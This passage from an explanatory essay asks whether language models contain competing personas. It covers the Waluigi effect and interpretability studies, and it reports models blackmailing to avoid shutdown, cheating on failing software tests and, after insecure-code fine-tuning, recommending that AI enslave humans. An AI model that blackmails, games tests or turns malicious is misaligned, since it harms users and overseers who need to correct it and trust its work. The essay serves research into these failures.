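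This result depends entirely on the condition about weight. If each copy got as much weight as Part 2, the probability of B would rise from 4.9 to 7.9 per cent and that of C would fall to 3.0. The theorem therefore protects against copies only where something already makes each family of parts share a single allotment of weight. Enforcing such a limit was the hard step for quotas too.

Another of their theorems, that any set of probabilities can be split into as many different parts as one likes, matters more for deciding whether hidden parts are real. The whole in the table came from two parts with opposite second choices, but multiplying two other parts gives almost exactly the same result. One gives A, B and C probabilities of 94.8, 2.6 and 2.6 per cent, and the other gives them 82.1, 8.9 and 8.9 (which don't quite add up to 100 because of rounding). These two parts differ only in how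 strongly they favour A.

Someone who saw only the whole could not tell whether its parts disagreed about B and C. So being able to write a model's output as a bargain between parts is not evidence that a bargain took place. That evidence would have to come from inside the network.

### Luigi and Waluigi

Users of language models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out the opposite character. They call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's mischievous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Lee and colleagues prove a version of it for their model.

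Suppose a developer raises the weight of the helpful part, which on its own would shift the whole by 5 units towards helpfulness. If the whole may move by only 2 units, other changes must cancel the remaining 3. If the other parts that lean towards helpfulness keep their weights, a part that leans the other way must gain weight.

Developers often limit how far training can move a model so that it keeps its existing abilities. But they train a model to be helpful in order to change its behaviour, so the limit may leave room for the whole 5 units. If it does, the theorem no longer requires the opposed part to grow.

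Another theorem compares two ways of making a bad outcome less likely while changing the model by the same small amount. A developer can reinforce the good persona, or can first bring out the bad persona and then suppress it. Under the theorem's assumptions, the second method always achieves a larger reduction, to a first approximation. Roughly speaking, this is because bringing out the bad persona gives the developer something else to adjust.

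The paper tests neither theorem on a trained network. A developer who deliberately brought out a hostile persona would face practical risks that the theorem leaves out, such as failing to suppress it completely. Lee and colleagues describe "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for components of the model.

### What researchers find inside

Other researchers have looked for personas inside the networks. A language model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. If these numbers differ consistently between when the model plays, for example, a pirate and when it plays a consultant, the difference defines a direction. Researchers can shift the activity in that direction and see how the model's behaviour changes.

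Pihlakas and colleagues list two papers from 2026 that use this method. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues extracted directions in several models' internal activity that corresponded to many different characters. The main direction tracked how much a model was acting as its usual helpful assistant. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim to be something else, and a hard push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Models also moved away from that end on their own, especially in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature, and this movement predicted harmful or bizarre behaviour. Keeping activity along this direction within a fixed range made the models more stable.

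This is much better evidence for personas than a theorem, because the researchers changed something inside the models and the character changed with it. It is weaker evidence that personas compete, since a model can move along a scale without a rival persona causing the move. Lu and colleagues describe the models as only loosely tethered to their usual persona, which suggests weak anchoring more than a takeover by another persona.

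In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that correspond to emotions. The direction for desperation helped to cause some bad behaviour, including blackmail by a model that faced being shut down and cheating by a model that kept failing software tests. This supports Brady's decision to stop Springdrift's pressure readings from loosening its safety gate. Desperation here affects which action the model takes, as the salience of hunger does in an animal. But it has no evident goal of its own, and it contributed to both blackmail and cheating.

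In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The code was the same, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would give users flawed code without telling them.

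In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI then looked inside models with this problem and found a pattern of activity that they called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made a normal model give malicious answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

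By the standard set out at the start, it makes sense to call a part an agent when its aim predicts behaviour better than a description of its machinery does. Describing the model as a malicious character predicts its answers about enslaving humans far better than a list of facts about insecure code does, so the description is useful, but it predicts the attitude of the whole model rather than of one part. When researchers turned the persona up or down from outside, it stayed at the level they set. These experiments give no sign that the persona does anything to keep its place, such as resisting the harmless examples or weakening the usual assistant.

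### Voices in the reasoning

Some recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the text can read like an argument in which the model proposes a method, objects to it, tries another and settles the disagreement. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Junsol Kim and colleagues found more questions and answers, changes of perspective and conflicts between viewpoints in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B than in ordinary models' answers. When they rewarded simpler models only for getting answers right, this conversational behaviour increased.

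That result suggests that the arguments are useful, which recalls Minsky's idea that a mind gets its abilities from many parts with different methods. Unlike Hunger and Sleep, the voices all serve the same reward, a correct answer, so they disagree about how to reach a goal, not which goal to pursue. The agents in Baum's Hayek machine are similar, but each of them has its own savings to gain or lose.

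One network also writes every line of the debate. It may have learned that objections tend to come before corrections, and corrections before right answers, without containing a separate critic. If the same critical voice prevailed on problem after problem, even when it was wrong, that would begin to look like dominance. But a debate that ends when the model gives its answer can help it solve a puzzle without any voice dominating in this way.
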